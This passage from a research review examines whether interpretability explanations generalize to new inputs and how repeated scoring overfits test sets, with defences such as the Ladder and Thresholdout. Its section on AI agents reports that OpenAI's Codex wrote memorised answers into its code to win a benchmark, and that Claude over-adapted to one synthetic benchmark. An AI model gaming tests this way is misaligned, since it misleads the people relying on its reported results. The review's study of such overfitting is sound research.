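The clearest success comes from *Interpretability at Scale*, which uses Boundless DAS to study how Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, decides whether an amount lies between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. The model is instructed to say yes only if it does. One causal account has a single true-or-false variable for whether the amount is above the lower price, and another adds a variable for the upper price. Boundless DAS found alignments with an IIA of 90% for the first account and 86% for the second. Two rival accounts, based on the midpoint of the prices and on the price range as a whole, reached only 70% and 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation.

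The team then kept the learned rotation fixed and changed the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | IIA before (%) | IIA after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New price range (lower price only) | 94 | 95 |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 86 | 83 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" | 86 | 83 |

For the first test, they trained a new alignment on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. This is a demanding change because $4, for example, is below the first range but inside the second, so features that only tracked the size of the amount would have failed. However, both ranges are $3 wide, so we can't tell whether the alignment depends on the width.

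When the answer words changed from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", the alignment transferred less well in the top three layers at the last token. The features there had probably begun to represent the word "Yes" or "No" rather than the result of the comparison. Pairs that used only "Yes" and "No" could not have shown this difference.

Each score is the highest across all the layers and tokens tested, so the best layer and token could have changed between tests. They probably didn't move far, because the pattern of scores across layers and tokens stayed similar (correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 with the main results).

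The same changes exposed a false alignment. In a model with random weights, which could not do the task at all, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, only slightly above the 66% that always giving the most common answer would score. On the changed prompts, the IIA fell to 0%.

An alignment can also be useful on unfamiliar inputs if it helps predict the model's mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used DAS to find the features for a causal variable on ordinary prompts, then copied the values of those features from each new prompt into several prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the resulting outputs matched what the causal account predicted from the model's answer to the new prompt, they took this as a sign that the model was still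 using the same mechanism and that its answer was probably right.

One study tested ten changes to the prompts across five tasks, and its method was the best predictor of whether the model's answers were correct for eight of the changes. The score is the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing gets 0.5. Changing the language of the names in the IOI task lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. The method scored 0.997 at predicting which of those answers were wrong, compared with 0.767 for the best measure based on the model's own confidence. When the price task used lira instead of dollars, the method scored 0.856 and confidence scored 0.631.

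Huang and colleagues found that some features in early layers had a high IIA but were still poor at predicting mistakes. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

### Explanations that failed

On new inputs, a simplified version of a model can make mistakes that the model doesn't make, or avoid mistakes that it does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, where the model has to choose the right closing bracket. They then compressed the vectors that determine where the model attends, using 1,000 training sequences to choose which dimensions to keep. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns,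 the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have expected mistakes that the original did not make.

Another simplification forced the model to attend to a single token at a time. It matched the original closely except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. So we can't correct for such errors by assuming that the real model is always a bit better, or always a bit worse, than its simplification.

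Models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. Compressing one attention head, which seems to copy words from earlier in the code, reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on repeated words in Java and to as low as 61% in programming languages the model had not seen. But Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so a change in the code that looks large to a researcher may have little effect on the model.

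Circuits can fail even when every input is of a familiar kind. In the original tests of the IOI circuit, the base and counterfactual sentences had the same place and object and differed only in the names. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) dropped this restriction and tested every combination of 1,000 base inputs and 1,000 counterfactuals. It did the same for a circuit that completes descriptions of Python functions and for one that completes a range of years with a later year.

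They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the full model's. It is zero if the two give every word the same probability, and large if the circuit gives little probability to words that have high probability under the full model.

| Task | Mean, matched pairs | Mean, any pairs | Worst, matched pairs | Worst, any pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 5.15 | 8.83 | 14.64 |
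| Python descriptions | 1.38 | 3.91 | 9.97 | 12.07 |
| Ranges of years | 0.08 | 2.09 | 0.60 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI case, the full model completed "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them". The circuit for predicting years did better than its scores suggest, because its top prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

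uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the looser pairing on the grounds that the published account of the IOI circuit mentions only names, so the place and object should not matter. This is reasonable, but it does ask more of the circuit than the original test did. The failures on matched pairs are harder to excuse. In one sentence, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The model chose Stephen and the circuit chose Jacob, although the counterfactual had the same place and object.

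A circuit's score also depends on what researchers put in place of the parts outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retests the IOI circuit with several reasonable replacements. The original researchers had replaced whole components with their average values and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median recovery was well over 100%. Using values from another input rather than averages generally lowered the score, as did making the replacement at every token.

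They also studied tiny models compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. In one of these models, one connection carries useful information only about the position of each token. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but copying its value from another input leaves the positions unchanged, so the circuit doesn't need it. Three automatic methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the search used the same kind of replacement that defined the correct circuit.

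### Models that changed their mechanism

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a case where an explanation works well for short prompts but poorly for long ones. The model reads a list of facts and answers a question about one of them. For example, the base input could be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier studies had found that models first work out the position of the relevant fact, here the fourth, and then retrieve the answer from that position, but the evidence was strong only for lists of two or three facts.

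To test this against other possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactuals such as "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the hidden vector at the last token into the base run. The output depends on what the vector carries:

| What the vector carries | Output on the base input |
|---|---|
| The position of the relevant fact (second) | jam |
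| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

The answer "pie" could also mean that the vector already contained the finished answer, so they ran a separate experiment to confirm the pointer.

With 20 facts, Gemma-2 2B relied on position alone only near the start and end of the list. In the middle, position determined only about 20% of its outputs, and the model relied more on the name and the pointer. Many of the other outputs were near the right position but not on it. This pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

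The wording of a prompt may matter as much as its length. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also varied with the template on IOI and on ranges of years, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

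This means that a circuit found with one set of templates may fail on another, and that averaging over many templates could produce a circuit that describes none of them well. It doesn't prove that the model uses a different algorithm for each template, because different components could carry out the same steps. *Certified Circuits* (2026) raises the related worry that a discovered circuit may reflect accidental features of the dataset, and aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to that dataset.

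### Is the explanation wrong or out of scope?

These results support an objection to testing explanations on new kinds of inputs. If an explanation fails on them because the model switches to a different mechanism, it may still be correct for the inputs it was meant to cover. Position seems to explain how models handle two or three facts, though it doesn't explain how they handle 20.

The IOI circuit shows how hard this can be to judge. According to its discoverers, the model finds the repeated name, rules it out and gives the other name. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds sentences that repeat the recipient's name too. For example, "Mary was happy" goes between the opening clause about John and Mary and the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. Both names then occur twice, so the discoverers'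 procedure no longer gives an answer, but GPT-2 Small still favours Mary with about 89% confidence.

The original circuit also favours Mary, and more strongly than the full model does:

| Times the prompt names the recipient | Full model's preference | Circuit's preference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

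The preference is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. The circuit does too well because researchers test it by replacing everything outside it with average values, which blocks the paths that would carry the information that Mary's name is repeated. The circuit therefore detects only John's repetition and always excludes his name. When Nainani and colleagues restored those paths, by adding 10 connections for two mentions and 20 for three, the ratios fell to about 0.77 and 0.78. The new circuits kept all 26 of the original circuit's components and all 110 of its connections.

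They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for its components, although they started from the original circuit when restoring the paths, which makes some reuse likely. A further search of the model's attention heads also found the original ones. But the account of what the components do fails on these prompts, and the original circuit no longer matches the model's behaviour. Whether the explanation transferred therefore depends on whether "explanation" means the list of components, the connections between them or the procedure they are supposed to carry out.

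To answer the objection, researchers should state in advance which inputs and interventions an explanation covers. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure by saying the model must have switched mechanisms. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to specify their test procedure and the exact task they expect a circuit to do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that causal inference already has tools for specifying when a result should carry over to new conditions.

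However, an explanation with a narrow scope is less useful. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that we often want to use explanations to learn about behaviour we haven't observed. An explanation that covers only the templates used to find it can't help with this. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in endless ways.

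An explanation is better if it covers when the model switches between mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the position, name and pointer mechanisms into one causal account, which applies broadly because it includes the conditions under which each mechanism matters. Its predicted next-word probabilities agreed 95% with the model's, and it also worked on much longer inputs with unrelated text between the facts.

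The objection is also much weaker when researchers change only how they pair the inputs. For example, the carry features failed on random pairs of sums, but the sums were of the same kind as before, so nothing about them would make the model add differently. The same is true of the looser pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used. A swap can still put the model into an unnatural state, and the model may process some inputs in the pool differently from others, but the failure can't be due to a new mechanism for new inputs.

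### What hiding the inputs leaves untested

A private test that uses published counterfactual types gives little evidence about other types, so the simplest improvement would be for the hosts to keep secret at least one way of pairing inputs. In the causal-variable track, the account predicts an output for any pair it covers, so the hosts could make new pairs from their existing private inputs without asking developers for more. They could also change the words the model uses to answer, as in the test with "True" and "False", which would help distinguish a variable from the word that usually expresses it.

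New kinds of inputs require more care. The benchmark's IOI account has a variable for which name occurs twice, and this variable has no single value if both names occur twice. It would be unfair to mark an alignment wrong on such a prompt unless the developer had claimed to cover it. Submissions could state their scope, such as "sentences with exactly one repeated name", and the hosts could then test them on unannounced kinds of inputs within that scope. The leaderboard would have to show the scope beside the score, or developers would gain by making their claims as narrow as possible.

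Publishing a separate score for each counterfactual type would also help, because an average can obscure a low score on one type. An alignment that scores 95% on three familiar types and 40% on a hidden one still averages 81%.

Circuits are harder to test this way, because changing the counterfactual can change the task. The hosts could first try a new type of counterfactual on a model whose circuit they already know, such as the one they trained for the circuit track. If the correct circuit failed there, the problem would be in the test.

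## How does repeated scoring on one test set fit explanations to it?

Even a test set with the right kinds of counterfactuals can become less reliable as developers reuse it. Every score is partly luck, because an alignment may do slightly better or worse on these particular pairs than on others. A developer who tries several versions and reports the highest score will tend to pick a lucky one, so the reported score will tend to be too high. This error can grow much faster if earlier scores also influence what the developer tries next, which is called adaptive reuse.

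### Picking the best of several scores

Suppose an alignment has a true IIA of $p$ and we test it on $n$ independent pairs. The standard error of its score is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If an alignment's true IIA is 80%, the standard error $\sigma$ of its measured IIA is 5.7 percentage points on 50 pairs and 1.3 points on 1,000. If we test $k$ equally good alignments whose sampling errors are independent, the best score exceeds their true IIA by $m_k\sigma$ on average, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 alignments, $m_k$ is 1.87.

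| Alignments tried | Inflation on 50 pairs (points) | On 1,000 pairs | On 15,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

The normal approximation slightly overstates the problem on small tests, because a score can't go above 100%. The exact figure for 20 alignments and 50 pairs is 9.9 points, so a developer whose 20 alignments are each right 80% of the time should still expect the best one to score about 90%. The first two test sizes in the table match the MCQA and IOI tests in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB).

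In practice, some alignments really are better than others, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. If the true IIAs vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck is

$$m_k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}},$$

and the real part is the same expression with $\tau^2$ on top. Suppose we try 20 alignments and $\tau$ is 4 points. On 50 pairs, the winner will appear to be 12.9 points better than the average alignment, but only 4.3 of those points are real. On 1,000 pairs, it will appear to be 7.8 points better, and 7.1 are real. The larger test gives a more accurate score and also picks a better alignment.

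### Letting earlier scores guide the next attempt

The inflation in the table grows slowly with the number of attempts because only the single best attempt counts. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compare this case with adaptive reuse. If a developer fixes all $k$ submissions before seeing any scores, the chance that any score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

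With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test items, there is a 95% probability that every score is within 3.6 points of its true value. For $k$ submissions and $n$ items, this margin grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, so 10,000 submissions would raise it by about a tenth.

This guarantee fails once the scores affect later submissions. Blum and Hardt demonstrate it with an attack on a test that has hidden yes-or-no answers:

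1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

The developer knows nothing about the task, so the true accuracy of the final submission is 50%. But on a test set of 4,000 items, each kept list is right about 50.6% of the time on average, because the attack discarded the unlucky ones. If the attack starts with 1,000 lists and keeps about 500, a majority vote among them should be right on about 61% of the test items. The best single list would score only about 52.6%. With $k$ submissions and $n$ items, the attack produces a bias of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so ten times as many submissions make the bias about three times as large.

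Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 items, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The final submission got an inflated score on those 4,000 but did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

The attack can't be copied exactly in the causal-variable track, because developers submit a featurizer rather than a list of answers, so they can't choose which pairs it gets right. However, a developer can do something similar by accident, by keeping each small change that raises the test score and building the next version on top of it. Some of those changes will have helped only by chance, and the final version combines them all. These chance gains can add up more with a flexible featurizer than with a choice among a few neurons.

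### The choices open to a researcher

An interpretability researcher can unintentionally select a lucky result at many points. The table lists some of the decisions involved in finding a single variable.

| Choice | Example options |
|---|---|
| Layer | Any of 32 in Llama2-7B |
| Token position | Last token of a city's name, the token before it, or last token of the prompt |
| Feature size | 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 directions |
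| Featurizer | Single neurons, principal components, DAS or an SAE |
| Mix of training counterfactuals | Pairs that flip the carry, random pairs, or half of each |

These options give up to 32 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 4,608 combinations. If every combination had a true IIA of 80% and their scores were independent, the best would typically score 96% or 98% on 50 questions. Nobody is likely to try them all, and their scores would not be independent. But a researcher who tries only 30, choosing them based on test scores, is already reusing the test set adaptively.

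The choice of random seed can also change the score without changing the explanation. Given the variation Chanin found in the Cause score of a single SAE, reporting the best of 20 runs would raise the score by about 0.035.

### The best of 32 layers

In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues tested each method at all 32 layers of Llama2-7B and reported the highest score on the test data. Their smallest test, on physical objects the featurizer had not seen, has about 4,000 pairs, so the standard error is about 0.8 points for a true score of around 60%. If all 32 layers were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, picking the best would raise the reported score by about 1.6 points on average.

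The layers are not equally good, though. For a city's country, for example, the early layers had no chance of scoring highest. If only five layers have a realistic chance, the inflation falls to 0.9 points.

Neighbouring layers also tend to do well or badly by chance on the same pairs, because each layer adds to the vector from the layer before. If the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because chance variation shared by all the layers raises or lowers their scores together and doesn't affect which layer scores highest. With a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the inflation from choosing among five layers would be about 0.4 points.

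The pairs aren't independent either, but this increases the inflation. The physical-object test uses only about 100 objects, each of which appears in many pairs. At the extreme, if all the pairs for an object succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to only about 100 observations, and the inflation among five correlated layers would be about 2.5 points. The true inflation is probably between this figure and the one for independent pairs.

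This inflation is too small to overturn RAVEL's main findings. Multi-task DAS beat ordinary DAS by 3.6 points on new entities, and both methods had the same 32 layers to choose from, so much of the inflation cancels out. It may not cancel completely, because a method that works about equally well at many layers has more chances of a high score by luck than one that works at only two. Small differences, such as the 0.2 points between the SAE and the linear adversarial probe, are not reliable.

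Huang and colleagues could easily have avoided the problem. They chose the number of directions for DAS using the validation set, which is as large as the test set. If they had also used the validation set to choose the layer, and then scored only that layer on the test set, the selection would not have inflated the result.

The best-layer scores in MIB are less reliable when the test has only 50 questions. With five equally good layers, a true IIA of 90% and the same correlation of 0.8, picking the highest-scoring layer would add about 2 points to the reported IIA. One new method in the 2025 competition beat DAS by three points at the best layer for the answer's position in Llama-3.1 8B, which is very weak evidence that the method is better.

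### What happened to heavily used test sets

The most popular test sets in machine learning seem to have held up well despite years of reuse, which suggests that adaptive reuse is less harmful in practice than in Blum and Hardt's attack. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, by following the original procedures closely. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet one, but attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images.

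The order of the models is better evidence of whether they overfit than the size of the drop. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. If overfitting were the problem, it should have hurt newer models most on the new images, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found little overfitting in a larger study of machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle.

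Blum and Hardt looked at one Kaggle contest in detail. Its 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, which the public leaderboard scored on 3,600 photographs. Another 8,400 private photographs determined the final ranking. The leading teams did slightly worse on the public photographs than on the private ones, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

One explanation is that people, unlike the attacker, may check only whether a new version beats the best one so far, and so learn little from the versions that don't. Another is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong about 85% of the images on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right about 27.8%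 of the images, and all were wrong about 4.7%.

Similarity between models limits overfitting for the same reason that correlated layers do. If two models are nearly always right about the same images, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy will also overstate the other's. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images and have a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, as long as they chose the models in advance. Accounting for the similarity raises this number about fourfold.

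The protection is smaller than the raw agreement suggests, because accurate models often agree by chance. For models with 76% accuracy, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 in which images they get right, which would cut the inflation from picking the best model by about a third. Mania and colleagues also ran an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, where the models agreed 97.5% of the time. Two models with 97% accuracy would agree about 94% of the time by chance, so the correlation is again about 0.6 and the protection is about the same.

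### A direct test of tuning on test data

Comparing scores on old and new test sets leaves some doubt about how much of a drop comes from overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, then picked the version with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The difference between the two versions' test scores shows how much tuning on the test set inflates the result.

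| Task | Inflation across eight models (points) | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1–0.2 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digit recognition) | 0.7–1.6 | 41% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 1.0–1.6 | 13% |

Most of the runs without inflation had none because the same version won on both sets. This happened least often on MRPC, a small dataset with noisy training. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images, those picked by test score did not clearly outperform those picked by validation score.

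Choosing every model's settings on the test set instead of the validation set did not change the ranking in three of the five tasks, and swapped a single pair of neighbouring models in the other two. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is relatively harmless if everyone does it, and want researchers to report it openly.

They support this partly by noting that the inflation was usually smaller than the variation between runs. That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation but not the inflation. A new method's one-point improvement may also be no larger than the inflation.

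Their condition that everyone tunes in the same way is also hard to meet. A team with a new method may try dozens of versions of it but copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper, so the inflation benefits only the new method. The experiment also used random search, where no version depends on an earlier score, and most runs stopped at 30 versions. Fregonara and colleagues expect methods that learn from earlier results to overfit more.

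### How far this applies to interpretability

The results from image recognition are reassuring mainly for large tests. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.2 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images and about 32 times as large on MCQA's 50 questions. A developer could overfit to MCQA after a few attempts, without the years of reuse that ImageNet has had.

We also don't know how similar different alignments are. Two DAS subspaces at neighbouring layers may succeed on nearly the same pairs, while a DAS subspace and a set of SAE features may not. Benchmark hosts could measure this by recording which pairs each submission gets right and calculating how often two submissions agree, as Mania and colleagues did for images. This would show how many attempts a test set can support.

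There is little direct evidence from interpretability benchmarks. The best circuit method in the 2025 competition showed no sign of overfitting to the public tests, but this result covers only one method on three combinations of model and task, after less than three months of submissions. We can't infer from it what several years of reuse would do.

### When AI agents do the tuning

AI agents can now make repeated attempts on a test set without supervision, which makes overfitting easier and faster. The best-documented examples in interpretability involve SAEs and methods for predicting a model's behaviour, rather than alignments scored by IIA.

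In the 2026 blog post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a researcher asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to raise the score of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark whose correct features are known because its data is artificial. Claude repeatedly proposed a change, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes, and wrote up the result. The main score, F1, measures how accurately the SAE's features activate when the correct ones do. It rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. The final score matched that of a classifier trained on the correct answers.

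Some of Claude's ideas were substantial, including an algorithm it adapted from a 2010 paper the researcher had not heard of. In a similar experiment by Bussmann, Claude agents reached 0.989 with a different technique, which removes an active feature if the SAE can reconstruct the data without it.

Neither result shows that the methods improve SAEs for real language models. The researcher who wrote the post suspects Claude adapted too much to the benchmark's one artificial model. On real models, the setting that had worked best for the 2010 algorithm seemed to break the SAE, and weaker settings gave no clear improvement. Testing a single change properly on SAEBench could cost over $1,000, because the scores are so noisy that each test needs several runs.

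More test data from the same artificial model would not fix this, because a method can adapt to how that model's features are arranged as well as to particular examples. The researcher planned to build artificial models with different properties. Holding some of them out would test for this kind of overfitting, much as holding out cities does in RAVEL.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) included held-out cases in *Pando*. They trained language models to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and tested whether interpretability tools helped another AI system predict the models' decisions. They then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the system. Claude Code tried 78 versions in about 25 hours and scored them only on the car-buying models that had not learned to explain their decisions. The table compares the final version with the best existing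 method.

| Models tested | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain in identifying the rule's inputs (points of F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Car buying, used for tuning | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Other decisions | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Models that explain themselves misleadingly | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The gains shrank on the held-out cases. About 60% of the improvement in identifying the rule's inputs carried over to other decisions. The accuracy gains are less certain because they are small compared with the margins of error. Claude Code found no new source of information inside the models. Most of the changes it kept were better ways to combine and present the output of existing tools.

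A much larger search produced clearer signs of overfitting. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind used an automated system called AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are classifiers that read a model's hidden vectors, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and used the best ones so far to generate more. The final design closed about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best one known.

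This was less than the validation scores had suggested. The team believes a large early improvement came mostly from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to suit the score it was using. Scoring each design with several seeds reduced the problem. One of the researchers later warned in a comment on the blog post about SAEs that many apparent gains from automated research may be noise, since AI systems can try far more ideas than people can.

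Some gains from such a search extend beyond the test. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), agents designed prediction models that were accurate and that a language model could understand from a written description. The improvements carried over to new datasets and new tests of understanding.

Agents can also fit a visible test set more directly, by writing its answers into their code. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to identify verses in transcripts of Quran recitations. Each agent made three runs and could see its score and the correct answers to the items it got wrong. Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's, but its programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers per run, many of them memorised answers, while Claude Code's contained none. The equivalent in RAVEL would be a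 featurizer that stored a change for each test city.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a held-out test set. They also told the agents about it, stopped showing them the correct answers, and kept the runs separate. The memorisation stopped, and Codex lost its large lead. On the held-out data, Codex was still better at identifying the verses and dividing the transcript between them, but it failed to reject a recording that was not a recitation, and this lowered its score. Because they made all these changes at once, we can't tell whether the held-out test set alone would have been enough.

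## What limits overfitting to a test set, and at what cost?

Benchmark hosts can slow overfitting by revealing less about the hidden data. Developers can avoid some overfitting by making their choices before they see a score. Some of these defences have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees are often weak for test sets as small as those in interpretability.

### Choosing first and scoring once

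The easiest defence is for the developer to choose the layer, subspace size and random seed on validation data, then submit a single alignment. If the test set has 1,000 independent pairs, the alignment's score has a 95% chance of being within 4.3 points of its true IIA, however long the developer spent tuning on other data. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) accepts an alignment for every layer, but its hosts could ask developers to declare one layer and could treat the other scores as a description of the model.

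A final test set that the host scores only once, like the private photographs in the Kaggle contest, enforces the same discipline, but only if each team has to choose a few final submissions in advance. In the forum thread *Will there be a hidden private test set or the final ranking will be determined by the open leaderboard?*, another competition host, DrivenData, explained that it would automatically select each team's best submission. An entrant rightly objected that this rewards people for submitting more.

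### Caps and rounding

A cap on submissions limits how much developers can learn about the test set, but the right cap depends on the size of the set. MIB's limit of two submissions a week allows 104 a year. If someone used them all for the random-answer attack that Blum and Hardt describe, a final submission with a true accuracy of 50% would score about 57% on a test of 1,000 items and 79% on a test of 50. The attack doesn't transfer directly to alignments, but it suggests that two submissions a week is much riskier for MCQA than for IOI.

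Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works even if the host rounds scores to the nearest $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.2 points on 1,000 items, because the attacker only needs a rough idea of which lists did better than chance. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which offers no protection on tests of ordinary size.

### The Ladder

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt introduced, reveals a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than a set step $\eta$. Let $s_t$ be the score of submission $t$ on the hidden data and $R_t$ the score the developer sees. Then

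$$R_t=\begin{cases}[s_t]_\eta & \text{if } s_t>R_{t-1}+\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $[s_t]_\eta$ is $s_t$ rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. The first submission always gets a score. Here is a stream of five submissions with a step of 2 points:

| Submission | Hidden IIA (%) | Needed for a new score | Developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | Any score | 72 |
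| 2 | 72.9 | Above 74 | 72 |
| 3 | 70.5 | Above 74 | 72 |
| 4 | 74.6 | Above 74 | 74 |
| 5 | 75.8 | Above 76 | 74 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the developer would probably have kept the second and fifth changes and dropped the third. With the Ladder, the second and third submissions look the same, so the developer can't build on a difference that may be due to luck. But if the fifth submission is a real improvement, the developer won't find out.

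The guarantee holds because a developer can see only a limited number of different sequences of replies. IIA can't exceed 100%, so a step of 2 points allows only about 50 new scores, and every other submission gets the same uninformative reply. Blum and Hardt bound the chance of a large error across all these sequences. With $k$ submissions and $n$ items, the error of the best score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for an ordinary leaderboard under attack. They also prove that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

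For realistic numbers, the guarantee is disappointing. The table gives the margin of error, in percentage points, that each procedure guarantees with 95% probability.

| Procedure | 50 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 15,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One submission | 19 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 submissions fixed in advance | 29 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 adaptive submissions, with the Ladder | 94 | 33 | 13 |

The step sizes in the last row, about 25, 10 and 5 points respectively, give the smallest margins. Steps that large would hide most real improvements.

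These are worst cases, and the Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulation. They adapted their attack to exploit the Ladder and ran it on 4,000 hidden labels, but the bias was no larger than they would expect from picking the best of the same number of random submissions. They used a version that sets its own step, the margin by which a new submission must beat the previous best. The step is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, calculated item by item. If two alignments disagree on a tenth of the pairs, the step is about 1 percentage point on 1,000 pairs, but on MCQA's 50 questions the new alignment must get at least three more right.

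This version had little downside in practice. When Blum and Hardt reran the Kaggle photo contest with it, only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Developers can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account has its own record of the best score. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ with $M$ accounts requires a test set of order $M/\varepsilon^3$, so ten accounts need about ten times as much data as one. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team. Opening more accounts then doesn't help, but a newcomer learns little until they beat another entrant.

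### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach. Their method, Thresholdout, uses the hidden data mainly to check a score that the developer already has. For each submission, the host does the following:

1. Compute the average score on the visible data and on the hidden data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, report the visible score.
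3. Otherwise, report the hidden score with fresh noise added, and deduct one from a budget. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, an alignment that scores 82% on visible pairs and 80% on hidden ones would usually get the reply 82%. The developer learns only that the two scores are close. If the hidden score were 71%, the reply would be about 71% and would use up part of the budget.

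The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single hidden item, so later submissions can't adapt much to particular items. The number of questions the host can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

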